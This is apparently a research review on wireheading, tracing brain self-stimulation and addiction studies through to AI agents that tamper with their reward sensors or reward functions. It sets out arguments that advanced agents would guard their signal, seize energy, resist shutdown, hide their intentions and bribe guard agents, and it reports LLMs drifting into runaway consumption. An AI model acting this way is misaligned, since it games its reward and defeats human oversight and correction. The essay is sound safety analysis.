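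*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*, by Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, describes the clearest case of compulsion, and Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes it at length. A 48-year-old woman had an electrode in her thalamus, a part of the brain that relays sensation, and stimulation gave her erotic sensations. At her worst she used the device all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial. She often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged for limits on her access, then soon demanded the device back.

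Here the pursuit of a signal led someone to alter the equipment that produced it, and her health suffered. She also seems to have rejected the desire even as she acted on it. *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* discusses philosophical accounts on which a person acts autonomously on a desire only if she endorses it, and by that standard she often did not act autonomously. But this is a single case, and Olds mentions cancer patients who stimulated themselves and stayed happier and deteriorated less than patients on drugs, although he gives no figures.

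### Wanting, liking and learning

Olds called the rewarding sites "pleasure centers". The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues argue that pleasure is only one part of reward. They use "liking" for the pleasure of a reward when it arrives, and "wanting" for the pull that a reward, or a cue for it, has on behaviour. They put both words in quotation marks because either process can occur without a conscious feeling.

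Researchers measure "liking" in rats by filming their faces. Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes, much as human babies do. Berridge, Venier and Robinson (1989) destroyed almost all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in part of some rats' brains. The rats stopped feeding themselves, but their faces still showed normal "liking" when sugar was put in their mouths. Wyvell and Berridge instead raised dopamine by injecting amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens, a target of the dopamine system. The rats worked harder for sugar when a cue for it appeared, but showed no more "liking" of the sugar itself.

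Berridge and Valenstein (1991) ran the experiment most relevant to self-stimulation, using hypothalamic electrodes that made rats eat. While the current was on, the rats' facial reactions to sugar showed no more "liking" and somewhat more dislike, which suggests that the current did not make food more pleasant. An earlier paper, *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962), had found that every rat that ate in response to such stimulation also pressed for it at a high rate. So an animal may work hard for a current that adds nothing to its pleasure in food, though facial reactions to sugar cannot show how the current itself feels.

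A signal can also be neither pleasure nor craving, but a means of learning. In many reinforcement learning algorithms, the quantity that drives learning is the prediction error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now).

V is the return the agent expects from a given state. If things turn out better than expected, the prediction error δ is positive, and V rises until δ is zero. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) argued that the firing of many dopamine neurons tracks δ. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, Redish (2004) worked out what would happen if a drug added a burst of dopamine that no expectation could cancel. δ would stay positive after every dose, and the value the brain assigns to taking the drug would keep rising, whether or not the drug still brought pleasure. The model predicts that rats will learn about a new cue for cocaine even when another cue already signals the dose, but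 Panlilio and colleagues (2007) found that the old cue blocked this learning.

These distinctions affect what we can conclude from self-stimulation. If the rats pursue pleasure, then a rat at the lever feels good, even if it loses weight. If they pursue what they "want", they may feel little pleasure when they get it. And if the current only makes a rat more likely to repeat the action that came before it, the rat need not have a goal, though the maze results suggest that rats do expect something at the end. Reward in a standard learning algorithm is closest to this last case because it only changes the policy, so collecting a lot of reward doesn't show that an agent enjoys anything.

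The object of "wanting" can also change. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* describes a woman who received brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease along with a drug that raises dopamine. In the first weeks she was euphoric, fell in love with two neurologists and tried to kiss people. Over time, her "wanting" narrowed to a persistent shopping addiction.

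### Drugs as false signals of benefit

The thirsty animals in the 1969 experiment ignored water sent straight to the stomach, and experiments with food had similar results. Berridge, in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, reviews studies in which rats could press a bar to send food straight to the stomach. In some studies they did not press at all, and in others they took only about 30 per cent of their normal calories. Rats that ignored the food did press when a taste of saccharin came with it. An animal that uses taste to judge whether something benefits it can be misled by anything that tastes right but provides no benefit.

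Nesse and Berridge (1997), in *Psychoactive Drug Use in Evolutionary Perspective*, argue that drugs send the brain a false signal that something beneficial has happened. Over most of evolution, good feelings came with events that tended to help survival or reproduction. Pure drugs and direct routes into the body, such as injection, bypass the senses and act directly on brain mechanisms, and they are too recent for humans to have evolved adaptations to them. Because the signal also acts on "wanting", people may keep taking a drug that no longer gives them pleasure. An electrode can produce a similar signal. *Rewiring reward in addiction* cites a study in which stimulation during surgery gave heroin-dependent patients an intense euphoria like that of heroin.

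*Cocaine Addiction as a Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning Disorder* (Keramati et al., 2017) uses Keramati and Gutkin's theory that reward is the fall in drive. A dose of cocaine is rewarding because it quickly moves an internal variable towards its set point, which reduces drive. The effect wears off, so the animal takes another dose. Over weeks of heavy use, the set point rises.

Use then escalates because holding the variable at a higher set point takes more cocaine. Suppose the variable loses a fifth of its excess over its natural level every ten minutes. To hold it 10 units above that level, the animal needs 2 units of cocaine every ten minutes. If the set point rises to 15 units above, it needs 3. Its drive without cocaine is also larger than before. The model fits earlier experiments by Ahmed and Koob (1998), in which rats with access to cocaine for an hour a day kept their intake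 steady, while rats with six hours a day took more and more. It also accounts for relapse after a single dose, and Keramati and colleagues confirmed some of its new predictions in rats.

The mathematics of drive reduction still holds for such an animal. It maximises its reward by staying close to its set point, but the set point has shifted to a state that is no longer good for it. So measuring its internal state accurately is not enough to protect an agent if experience can also shift its set points.

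The story of rats that work for a reward until they die is closer to the truth when the reward is a drug. Bozarth and Wise (1985) gave rats unlimited access to intravenous drugs for 30 days, and 90 per cent of those on cocaine and 36 per cent of those on heroin died. Both drugs are poisonous, so neglecting food may not explain all of these deaths.

### People who leave the signal alone

Most people who try an addictive drug do not become addicted. In a survey of some 8,000 Americans, about 17 per cent of those who had ever used cocaine had at some point been dependent on it, compared with 23 per cent for heroin and 32 per cent for tobacco (Anthony, Warner and Kessler, 1994). Addiction also often depends on circumstances. Robins (1993) reports that only about 5 per cent of American soldiers who had been addicted to heroin in Vietnam were addicted again within a year of coming home.

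In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir and colleagues (2007) let rats choose between cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, and 94 per cent preferred the saccharin. This is good evidence that cocaine does not override every other reward, but saccharin is itself a false signal of calories. Foresight may matter more in people, who can predict what cocaine would do to their other goals. The discussion of trained agents below returns to this argument.

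The philosopher Robert Nozick offered a cleaner test in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He described a machine that could give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, while you floated in a tank with electrodes in your brain, unaware that you were there. Nozick expected most people to refuse to use it, and inferred that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside. When Weijers (2014) asked students a version of the question, 84 per cent refused.

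People may have refused to enter the machine only because they preferred the life they already had. De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, tested this by asking students to imagine that they had been in the machine all along and could now leave. When he said nothing about their real life, 46 per cent chose to stay. When he said they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50 per cent stayed, and when he said they were really prisoners, 87 per cent stayed. Far more people should have left if contact with reality were decisive, but it is hard to see why about half would leave in the first version if people cared only about pleasant experience. Attachment to the status quo therefore explains much of the usual refusal but probably not all of it. Weijers also asked which life would be better for a stranger who had already spent time both in and out of the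 machine, and answers were almost evenly divided.

Small groups of students gave these answers to imaginary choices. They had never felt what the machine provides, so their answers are weak evidence about what they would do after a week inside it.

### People who aim at happiness

Without an electrode or a drug, a person who wants a better signal can only try to feel happier. *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Unhappy?* (Mauss et al., 2011) found that this can backfire. In the first study, women who valued happiness more highly reported lower wellbeing, but only if their lives had little stress. In the second, some women read a fake newspaper article on the benefits of happiness. All the women then watched a happy or a sad film clip. After the happy clip, those who had read the article felt less happy than the others, apparently because they were disappointed with how they felt. The sad clip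 produced no such difference. The effect seems to occur only when people expect to be happy and have nothing else to blame if they aren't.

Later studies have narrowed the claim. Ford and colleagues (2015) found that people who were more motivated to pursue happiness had lower wellbeing in the United States but higher wellbeing in Russia and East Asia, where people tended to pursue happiness through other people. They found no clear relation in Germany. In experiments by Ferguson and Sheldon (2013), people who tried to feel happier while listening to cheerful music became happier than people who only listened. Zerwas and colleagues (2024), with more than 1,800 participants, separated the wish to be happy from worry about being happy enough, and found that only the worry was associated with lower wellbeing. So the harm seems to come more from checking and judging the signal than from wanting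 it to be high. Most of this later evidence is correlational, however, and unhappy people may have more reason to worry about happiness.

### What carries over to designed agents

Rossi and Stutz's rats pressed reliably for food and water on every day of training, but half of them nearly stopped when a more rewarding lever became available. An artificial agent that has long recharged sensibly could change in the same way. The rats' hunger stayed intact throughout, so a designer cannot assume that an accurate gauge of an agent's needs will keep it alive if another reward can override them.

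Other features of the animal results depend on bodies. Rats tire and sleep, and stimulation at some brain sites eventually satiates them. Software has no such limits, and doesn't develop tolerance or withdrawal, unless someone builds them in. The simulated forager in *Simple Aesthetic Sense and Addiction Emerge in Neural Relations of Cost-Benefit Decision* shows both tolerance and withdrawal, but only because its designers gave it a simulated neuron that adapts to repeated reward. The disappointment that Mauss and colleagues describe also requires an agent whose judgement of its own state affects that state, and an ordinary reward function doesn't include that feedback.

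The rats also relied on surgeons to implant the electrode, and they learned to press the lever because they had been rewarded for pressing it. They could not work out that a week at the lever would kill them. An agent that can read its own code and predict the results of its actions might find its reward signal without having been rewarded for touching it, and would know the harm beforehand. The woman with the thalamic electrode is a better comparison for such an agent than any rat, because she understood the device, altered it, and saw the harm. People who turn down cocaine or the experience machine also understand the offer, but they refuse because they already care about other things. Whether an artificial agent would refuse depends on whether it has any goal besides the signal.

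## Would an optimal agent seize its own signal, and would that be dangerous?

The simplest case to analyse is an agent that cares only about its signal and is optimal, meaning that it always takes the action with the highest expected return given everything it has observed. Nobody can build such an agent for the real world, and whether training on reward produces anything similar is a separate question, discussed later. The optimal agent is still worth studying because its behaviour depends only on its reward and its situation.

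### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) studies agents that can alter what they observe. These agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations, treats shorter programs as more probable, and picks the action with the highest expected total of future rewards. No real computer could carry out the full calculation.

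A delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent change its inputs before they reach it. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a small program. The box runs the program on the input from the environment, and the agent observes the result. At first the program passes everything through unchanged. The agent doesn't know about the box in advance, but Ring and Orseau assume the agent has explored enough to discover it. They ask what four kinds of agent would do.

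| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | The reward it observes, between 0 and 1 at each step | Yes, to set the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | The chance of soon observing that it has reached a goal | Yes, if faking the observations is quicker than reaching the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Yes, to produce a sequence it can predict |
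| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Not consistently, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself |

The warehouse robot is most like the first of these. Ring and Orseau work out how sure such an agent must be that the box exists before it will certainly use it. Let P be the probability it gives to the box and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Setting the reward to 1 is worth more than P per step. Leaving the box alone is worth less than P × r̄ + (1 − P), even if we assume that the agent would earn a perfect reward in any world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once P is greater than 1/(2 − r̄). An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will use it by the time it is 67 per cent sure the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 by the time it is 91 per cent sure. Expecting more reward without the box can delay its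 use, but the agent still has a reason to use it unless that reward is perfect.

The reward-maximising agent can overwrite its reward and leave the rest of its input alone, so it still sees the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they no longer see it. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI, since it behaves as its designers intended. But its designers intended it only to learn, so it would have no particular reason to do useful tasks such as delivering parcels.

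### Agents that can lose their own code

In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau put the agent at risk by placing its program inside the environment, which can change it. They also introduce a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its program is still the original one, and 0 otherwise.

They then consider a special case in which the environment can replace the reward-maximising agent only with a "simpleton", a program that takes the same action forever and makes the box output a reward of 0. As long as the original program is running, it sets its reward to 1. The survival agent also gets 1 exactly when its program is intact, so the two agents behave identically. Whatever task its designers rewarded, the reward-maximising agent now acts only to keep its program unchanged.

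Ring and Orseau present this as a "statement" with an "argument" rather than a theorem. It applies to an agent that already knows its environment fully, though they expect a learning agent to eventually behave the same way. It also depends on the simpleton receiving less reward than the original. If losing its program didn't reduce the agent's reward, the agent would have no reason to protect the program.

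Seeking survival can also make an agent timid. Suppose the environment deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent considers deletion likely enough, it never tries the action again, so it never finds out whether the danger has passed.

### The delusion function

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem with a single formula. A judge looks at the state of the world and issues a true reward. What the agent receives is

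observed reward = d(true reward),

where d, the delusion function, describes what the agent's sensor does to the reward on its way in. If the sensor works, d leaves every number unchanged. If the agent has fixed the sensor to report 1, then d turns every number into 1. The agent's action can change both the world and d.

Their example is a chess player that gets 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. Suppose it would win 60 per cent of its games, draw 20 per cent and lose 20 per cent. Its expected reward per game is then 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 if it plays without tampering. If it sets its sensor to always report 1, it gets 1 even when it loses every game. An agent that maximises observed reward will therefore tamper with the sensor.

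An agent that maximises the true value of the board position will not seize its signal, because it counts a lost game as lost whatever the sensor reports. Everitt and Hutter call this a utility agent, and compare it and the reward agent with people offered Nozick's experience machine. The reward agent would plug in, while the utility agent would refuse. Building a utility agent is difficult because somebody has to write down the true value of every state in terms the agent can use. Its immunity may also depend on its internal design. *Superintelligence and wireheading*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical utility agent in which one component chooses actions and another rates them. If the first became very good at getting high ratings, it might rewire the second and then protect it. A commenter replies that it is unclear why this would happen, since designers would normally train the choosing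 component to make the current decision well, not to raise future ratings.

Learning the true values from the reward does not solve the problem by itself, as a second version of the chess example shows. The player now thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that it is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. If the player loses with a working sensor, the expected value is −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, so it should aim for the neutral position. But it could also lose on purpose and set the sensor to report 1. The player would take that reward as proof that losing is good, so it gives this plan a value of 1 and chooses it.

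The player's mistake is planning to trust evidence that it knows it will have fabricated. A robot that learned its own set point from a satisfaction score could make the same mistake by settling on whatever set point was easiest to satisfy. Everitt and Hutter propose a constraint on actions to prevent this, which is covered below with the other design remedies.

Everitt and Hutter also ran a toy simulation with 20 states, in which the reward-maximising agent always moved to a state where the sensor reported the maximum reward of 3. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents like AIXI, includes a grid with one tile that lets the agent replace every reward with a number of about 10¹⁶. These demonstrations confirm that tampering can yield the most reward, but their programmers supplied the means of tampering, so they provide little evidence of how easily an agent would find one. Everitt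 and Hutter's analysis also covers only a single action followed by a single reward, so it can't be used to predict what the agent would do next.

### Finding the incentive in a diagram

The delusion function describes the result of tampering but not where it happens. To show where, Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, which represent a decision problem with arrows from causes to effects. Squares are decisions, diamonds are rewards, and circles are anything else that matters. Dotted arrows into a square show what the agent knows when it decides.

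A small diagram for the warehouse robot has one square, for its action, and one diamond, for its reward. Its four circles are the battery's charge, the condition of the gauge, the gauge's reading, and the program that computes the reward. The arrows make three routes from the action to the reward:

- action → charge → reading → reward
- action → condition of the gauge → reading → reward
- action → reward program → reward

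An agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if that thing lies on a route from one of its actions to a reward. The top route is the intended one. The middle route passes through the condition of the gauge, so the robot may have an incentive to tamper with the reward function's input. The bottom route may give it an incentive to tamper with the reward function itself. Putting the reward program out of the robot's reach removes the bottom route but leaves the middle one.

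A diagram can prove that an incentive is absent but not that it is present, because an arrow means only that one thing *may* affect another. For example, if the reward program gave the maximum reward in every state, the robot would gain nothing by rewriting it, though the arrow would still be there. The proof of absence also depends on the diagram being accurate. A designer who seals the gauge can remove the arrow from the action to the gauge's condition, but the arrow still belongs in the diagram if the robot can break the seal.

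Everitt and colleagues illustrate the two incentives with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function at first rewards rocks by mistake, and the user will correct it if the agent walks past. Two tiles let the agent change the rewards for rocks and diamonds. The optimal agent sets both to +1 and collects everything. In another version, the agent sees only four tiles at a time and can add fake diamonds to its view, as if taping small pictures to its camera lens. The optimal agent fills its view with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area, where the reward function counts them.

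In a homeostatic reset, the robot presses on the gauge's wire to make the gauge show no deficit, which is input tampering. Everitt and colleagues give a close parallel in which a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. If the robot instead lowered its set point to its present charge, the drive would also fall to zero, but this would be reward-function tampering because the set point is part of the formula.

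The distinction matters because input tampering can have a drawback that reward-function tampering lacks. If the agent and its reward function rely on the same observations, a false reading also deprives the agent of information it may need to earn later rewards. In the diagram, this adds a path from the reading through the robot's next action to its next reward. Everitt and colleagues note that this partly curbs the incentive to tamper with the input, but not if the reward function has its own sensor. The drawback also disappears if the agent has no later reward left to earn, which matters for a robot that has just reset its gauge.

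### Would it stop there?

*Artificial intelligence wireheading*, a question on a discussion forum, suggests that an agent that had set its signal to the maximum would "brick" itself, meaning that it would ignore commands and lose interest in doing anything else. Safeguards would only delay this, since a more intelligent agent would find a way past them. *The Lebowski Theorem*, an essay on arguments against catastrophic risk from AI, sets out a more general argument that, for any disaster an AI might cause in pursuit of its goal, some way of wireheading is faster and more likely to work. The AI would therefore wirehead and become useless rather than dangerous.

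But a high signal now does not guarantee a high signal later. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) pointed out that an agent that finds an easy way to get high reward won't be inclined to stop. It added that if a person supplies the reward, the agent may have an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) developed this into a detailed argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Cohen and Hutter summarise it in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The argument then goes as follows:

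1. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. Its reward may equal the number on the box or the number the camera sees.
2. The agent can test them cheaply by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward matches the paper, so it rejects the first hypothesis.
3. From then on, it acts to make the camera see a 1, for as long as possible.
4. Asteroids, cosmic rays or people might interfere with the camera. The agent can always use more energy to make this less likely, so it competes with people for energy, and a sufficiently capable agent wins.

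The magic box matters because it shows that an agent can go wrong even when the number on the box perfectly measures what people want. This happens because any measure has to reach the agent through some physical channel.

In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interviewer raises much the same objection as *The Lebowski Theorem*, that it is surely easier for an agent to change a line of its own code than to take over the world. Cohen answers that changing the code would not be enough, because if people noticed, they would shut the agent down the next day and it would lose all the reward it could have had afterwards. *The Lebowski Theorem* treats wireheading and seizing power as alternatives, but an agent that cares about the distant future has a reason to seize power so that it can keep wireheading.

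*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) reaches the same conclusion with the example of a bear. A trainer can teach a cub tricks by rewarding it with fish, but a full-grown grizzly can take the fish. The paper adds that an agent which expected people to stop it would have to hide its intentions until it could succeed, so it might behave well for a long time purely as a tactic. This is troubling if true, because good behaviour would no longer be evidence of safety. But the paper relies on Cohen, Hutter and Osborne for the claim that tampering is optimal, so it isn't independent support for that claim.

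### What each view has to assume

Both views can be right about different agents.

| | The agent sits idle if | The agent guards its signal if |
|---|---|---|
| Planning horizon | It cares only about reward in the near future | It cares about reward far into the future |
| Knowledge of its own workings | It knows how to raise the signal but foresees no interruption | It also knows what could lower the signal again, including people |
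| Ability to act | It can reach the signal but cannot protect it | It can protect the signal without running a greater risk |
| Cost of interruption | It loses no reward | It loses reward |

The planning horizon matters most. Cohen says that an agent would act to raise its chance of maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. If an interruption would deprive the agent of all million years of reward, this improvement is worth 0.0000009 of that reward, or almost eleven months of it. An agent that discounts with γ = 0.9 per step values its entire future at only ten steps' worth of reward, so the same improvement is worth about a hundred-thousandth of one step's reward. Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent would not behave as the argument predicts, partly because experiments would take up too much of the time it cares about.

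An agent whose reward is already at the maximum still has reason to pursue small gains in security, because it loses no reward by spending an afternoon reinforcing a door, unless its designer has penalized effort. But risk limits what it will do. Cohen says that an agent which is almost certain of its future reward should become wary of doing anything new, such as taking its own computer apart. This weakens the claim that the agent would always want more energy, since it should stop when the next precaution would endanger its reward more than the threat it removes. However, it might not reach that point until long after it had become a serious danger to people.

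To tamper with its reward, an agent also needs to know a good deal about how it works. Cohen thinks that an agent which only plays chess would probably never consider tampering. "I get reward for winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one involving a planet, a computer and a program that checks the board, and the agent has few ways to test the difference through chess moves. An agent that has to understand computers and cameras to do its job could form the more complex hypothesis much more easily. Everitt and Hutter's chess player tampers because they gave it both an action that changes its sensor and accurate beliefs about the result. Bengio and colleagues also say that an agent which had never tampered during training would need a good understanding of computing and machine learning to see that tampering would work.

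The argument partly assumes the agent's ability to act through its definitions. In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen explains that a "sufficiently advanced" agent is one that could take over the world if it wanted to. He doesn't expect an AI of human ability to pose this danger, except by helping to build stronger ones. The argument therefore concerns what such an agent would do with its power, and leaves open whether anyone will build one. A weaker agent that foresaw being caught might wait, or might not tamper at all.

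Using other agents as guards might not help. Cohen argues in the interview that if the guards also maximise reward, a stronger agent could offer them maximal reward forever in exchange for staying out of the way, and they would have no reason to refuse. This assumes that the guards believe the offer and that all the premises above apply to them too.

### The robot that has reset its gauge

Whether a homeostatic agent would guard its signal depends on how the designer turns the reading into reward. The warehouse robot's reward could equal the fall in drive, as in Keramati and Gutkin's theory. Alternatively, the robot could get one point for every step at which the gauge shows the set point, and nothing once the robot has stopped working.

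Under the points rule, a robot whose gauge already shows the set point still has a lot of future reward to protect. Suppose that at each later step there is a 1 per cent chance that something will end its rewards for good. With γ = 0.9, its expected return is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about 9.2. Reducing the chance of interruption to 0.1 per cent raises the return to about 9.9. With γ = 0.999, the same precaution raises it from about 91 to about 500. The gauge shows the set point in every case, so the whole gain comes from the lower risk of interruption.

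A robot gets the same benefit from securing its electricity supply even if its gauge is accurate and its battery is full. Cohen accepts that even an agent that actually wanted the number on the magic box to be high might seek power to make sure of it. Tampering adds to the danger because people who would correct the gauge then threaten the robot's reward, and the robot no longer has a reason to do anything useful for them.

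The points rule also gives the robot a reason to keep its real battery charged after resetting the gauge. In the earlier example, the robot starts with a deficit of 0.8 and runs flat four steps after the reset, so it would collect four points, worth about 3.4 with γ = 0.9. If it also drove to the dock and kept itself running, its return would approach 10. This robot is close to Ring and Orseau's survival agent, which feeds its reward function false inputs while keeping itself in existence.

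The fall-in-drive rule leads to stranger behaviour. As calculated earlier, the robot loses nothing by running flat once it has reset its gauge, so it has no reason to go to the dock or to stop an engineer from switching it off permanently.

The robot does, however, have a reason to stop the engineer from repairing the gauge. If she repairs it three steps after the reset, when the true deficit is 0.95, the recorded drive jumps from 0 to 0.90 and the robot gets a reward of −0.90. After discounting, this is a loss of 0.66, slightly more than the 0.64 it gained by tampering. If the robot expects a repair, it may therefore leave the wire alone, but if it can prevent the repair, it has a reason to do so and then let its battery run down. An optimal robot would do this even knowing its true charge, because its reward would no longer depend on that charge.

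A robot under the points rule would have reason to keep running but might fail by accident. Ring and Orseau's reward-maximising agent can survive because it changes only its reward and still receives true information about the world. If the gauge is the warehouse robot's only source of information about its battery, then after a reset neither the robot nor its reward function can detect the deficit. The robot could charge on a fixed schedule, or estimate its charge from the distance driven. But batteries lose capacity with age, so a robot relying on an old estimate could run flat on its way to the dock while its gauge still showed 90 per cent.

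## Does a cap on the signal stop an agent from exploiting it?

If agents tamper because it gets them more reward, a designer could try to limit how much reward the signal can give. The fall-in-drive reward has such a limit, since its return can never exceed the starting drive. In the best-known experimental case of an agent exploiting an internal reward, the signal had no such limit.

### Curiosity, surprise and a drug

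A curiosity reward rewards an agent for encountering things it cannot predict. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this reward alone. Each agent learned to predict the results of its actions, and its reward was the size of its error. Familiar places become predictable and stop giving reward, so the agent moves on. One version scored more game points than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games tested. The agents also tended to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they already knew well.

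Burda and colleagues then put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. The agent cannot learn to predict the next picture, so changing the channel keeps producing reward. This is farming, because the prediction error is real. The television drastically slowed learning, although agents sometimes still found the maze's own reward. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem back to 1991. The first proposed solution was to reward only errors that shrink with practice, which excludes errors about pure noise. Another approach has the agent attend mainly to things its own actions affect, but this fails when the agent can change the channel.

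The opposite design rewards an agent for avoiding surprise. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle holds that living things act to keep their long-run surprise low. The surprise of an observation is −log p, where p is the probability the agent's model gave it. If the possible observations form a finite list, surprise cannot fall below zero, so this signal has a limit. But an agent might reach that limit without doing anything useful. The review *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's objection that the best way to reduce surprise would be to stay in a dark room and never come out.

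Friston and his colleagues reply that surprise depends on what the agent's model expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* explains that an animal has prior beliefs, some of them innate, that make low blood sugar or dehydration surprising, so most animals would find a long stay in a dark room very surprising. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* builds such preferences into the score an agent gives its plans, and adds that a bat might be content in the dark. This answers the objection for animals because evolution supplied their expectations, but an artificial agent needs a designer to supply them. If the warehouse robot expects its gauge to read full, it can meet that expectation by pressing on the loose wire.

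Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to produce addiction in the video game Snake, using Redish's model. The snake grows when it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself. Besides the usual seed, the grid held a "drug" that paid more but made the snake grow by several cells at once, so that later meals became harder to reach. The paper derives a condition that guarantees addiction, meaning that the agent prefers the drug even though this lowers its total reward:

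(k − 1)/γ > n² − L₀

Here k is the drug's reward as a multiple of the seed's, n is the width of the grid (eight cells), and L₀ is the snake's starting length (four cells), so the right side is 60. According to the paper, its stronger drug, with k = 6 and γ = 0.9, meets the condition, but the left side is about 5.6. To meet the condition, k would have to exceed 55, and a second condition would then require each drug to add at least 56 cells, which would almost fill the grid.

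A weaker drug might still be addictive, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Agents that could earn reward from the drug scored lower than agents that got no reward from it. But they ate only slightly more drugs than seeds, and the difference was not significant. Behzadan and colleagues suggest that the agents had settled on a mediocre policy, which describes the result better than addiction does.

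### The case for bounded goals

In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) argues that designers should copy the limits found in biology, where too much food or water harms the need it was meant to serve. An agent that loses points for excess as well as for shortage has less reason to take extreme actions, which should reduce the damage from Goodhart's law. An agent with several needs must also balance them, because food cannot make up for a lack of water. Pihlakas even says that specification gaming "should not be possible" in benchmarks scored this way.

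The argument about incentives is only partly right, because a limit on the reward for each step does not limit the total. A robot under the points rule therefore still has a reason to guard its signal. The fall-in-drive reward limits both the reward for each step and the total.

Pihlakas tested agents in small grids, with different layouts for training and testing. When more food was always better, three versions of DQN, a standard learning algorithm, averaged about 19.9 points a step. GPT-4o mini, a language model given only one trial on each task, and a set of handwritten rules did equally well. When overeating also lost the agent points, the handwritten rules still scored 8.2 a step, but DQN scored about −91 and GPT-4o mini about −93, no better than an agent that moved at random. The task was possible, since the handwritten rules succeeded, so a bounded goal can be much harder to learn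 than an unbounded one. No agent could tamper with its own hunger reading, so the experiment didn't test whether a bounded goal prevents tampering.

### Language models with a set point

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, removed the grid and asked language models to hold a number near its target. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, in ten runs of 100 steps for each task. At every step the model saw the current values and its reward, and replied with an amount to consume. Both models largely succeeded with one number, but when they had to hold two independent numbers, both often drove one far above its target, in many cases after a long period of good control.

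The most extreme example comes from GPT-4o mini. Starting at step 31, it consumed 15 units of one resource, then 20, then 25. It kept raising the amount by five, with a few interruptions, until it consumed 325 units at step 99, and the number finished 10,978 above its target. In another run, the same model kept both numbers close to target for about 40 steps, then let one drift to 227 above its target.

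The models were not doing this for the reward, which fell as the excess grew. GPT-4o mini lost more with almost every step. It ignored an accurate signal, which is a different failure from wireheading. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several causes, including that models fall back on unbounded maximisation when confused and that they copy their own recent answers. Copying fits the steady increase of five better, at least in that run. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a later account of the work, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add that models sometimes stopped correcting random changes in one of the numbers, and once in both. Some runs went well to the end. Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, so these results may be a poor guide to current ones.

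### A signal that can pay at most 0.75

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave agents a homeostatic reward with a provable cap and an action that let them satisfy it directly. The agents worked in two simulated grids and saw only a seven-by-seven area around them. In DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. An agent that succeeds at step t receives 1 − 0.9t/T, where T is the step limit, and one that fails receives 0.

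Each agent also had three needs:

- Explore, which falls by 0.1 when the agent sees a view that is new in that episode.
- Grasp, which falls by 1 when the agent picks up an object (in KeyCorridor, only a key).
- Open, which falls by 1 when a door opens, closes or unlocks (in KeyCorridor, only when the locked door opens).

Each of the three needs starts an episode at 0.5, grows by a fixed amount at each step, and stays between 0 and 1. The drive is the sum of the squared needs. The agent's reward is the task reward plus the fall in drive. The needs are a proxy for progress on the task. They do not measure viability, because nothing happens to an agent whose needs stay high. An agent that exploits them therefore neglects the task rather than its own upkeep.

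The grids have a seventh action, "done", that normally does nothing. In some runs Metoyer enabled reward-input tampering by making this action set all three needs to zero, and the agent received the resulting fall in drive as reward.

By the return identity for drive reduction, an agent can earn no more from the signal than its starting drive, which is

D₀ = 0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.75.

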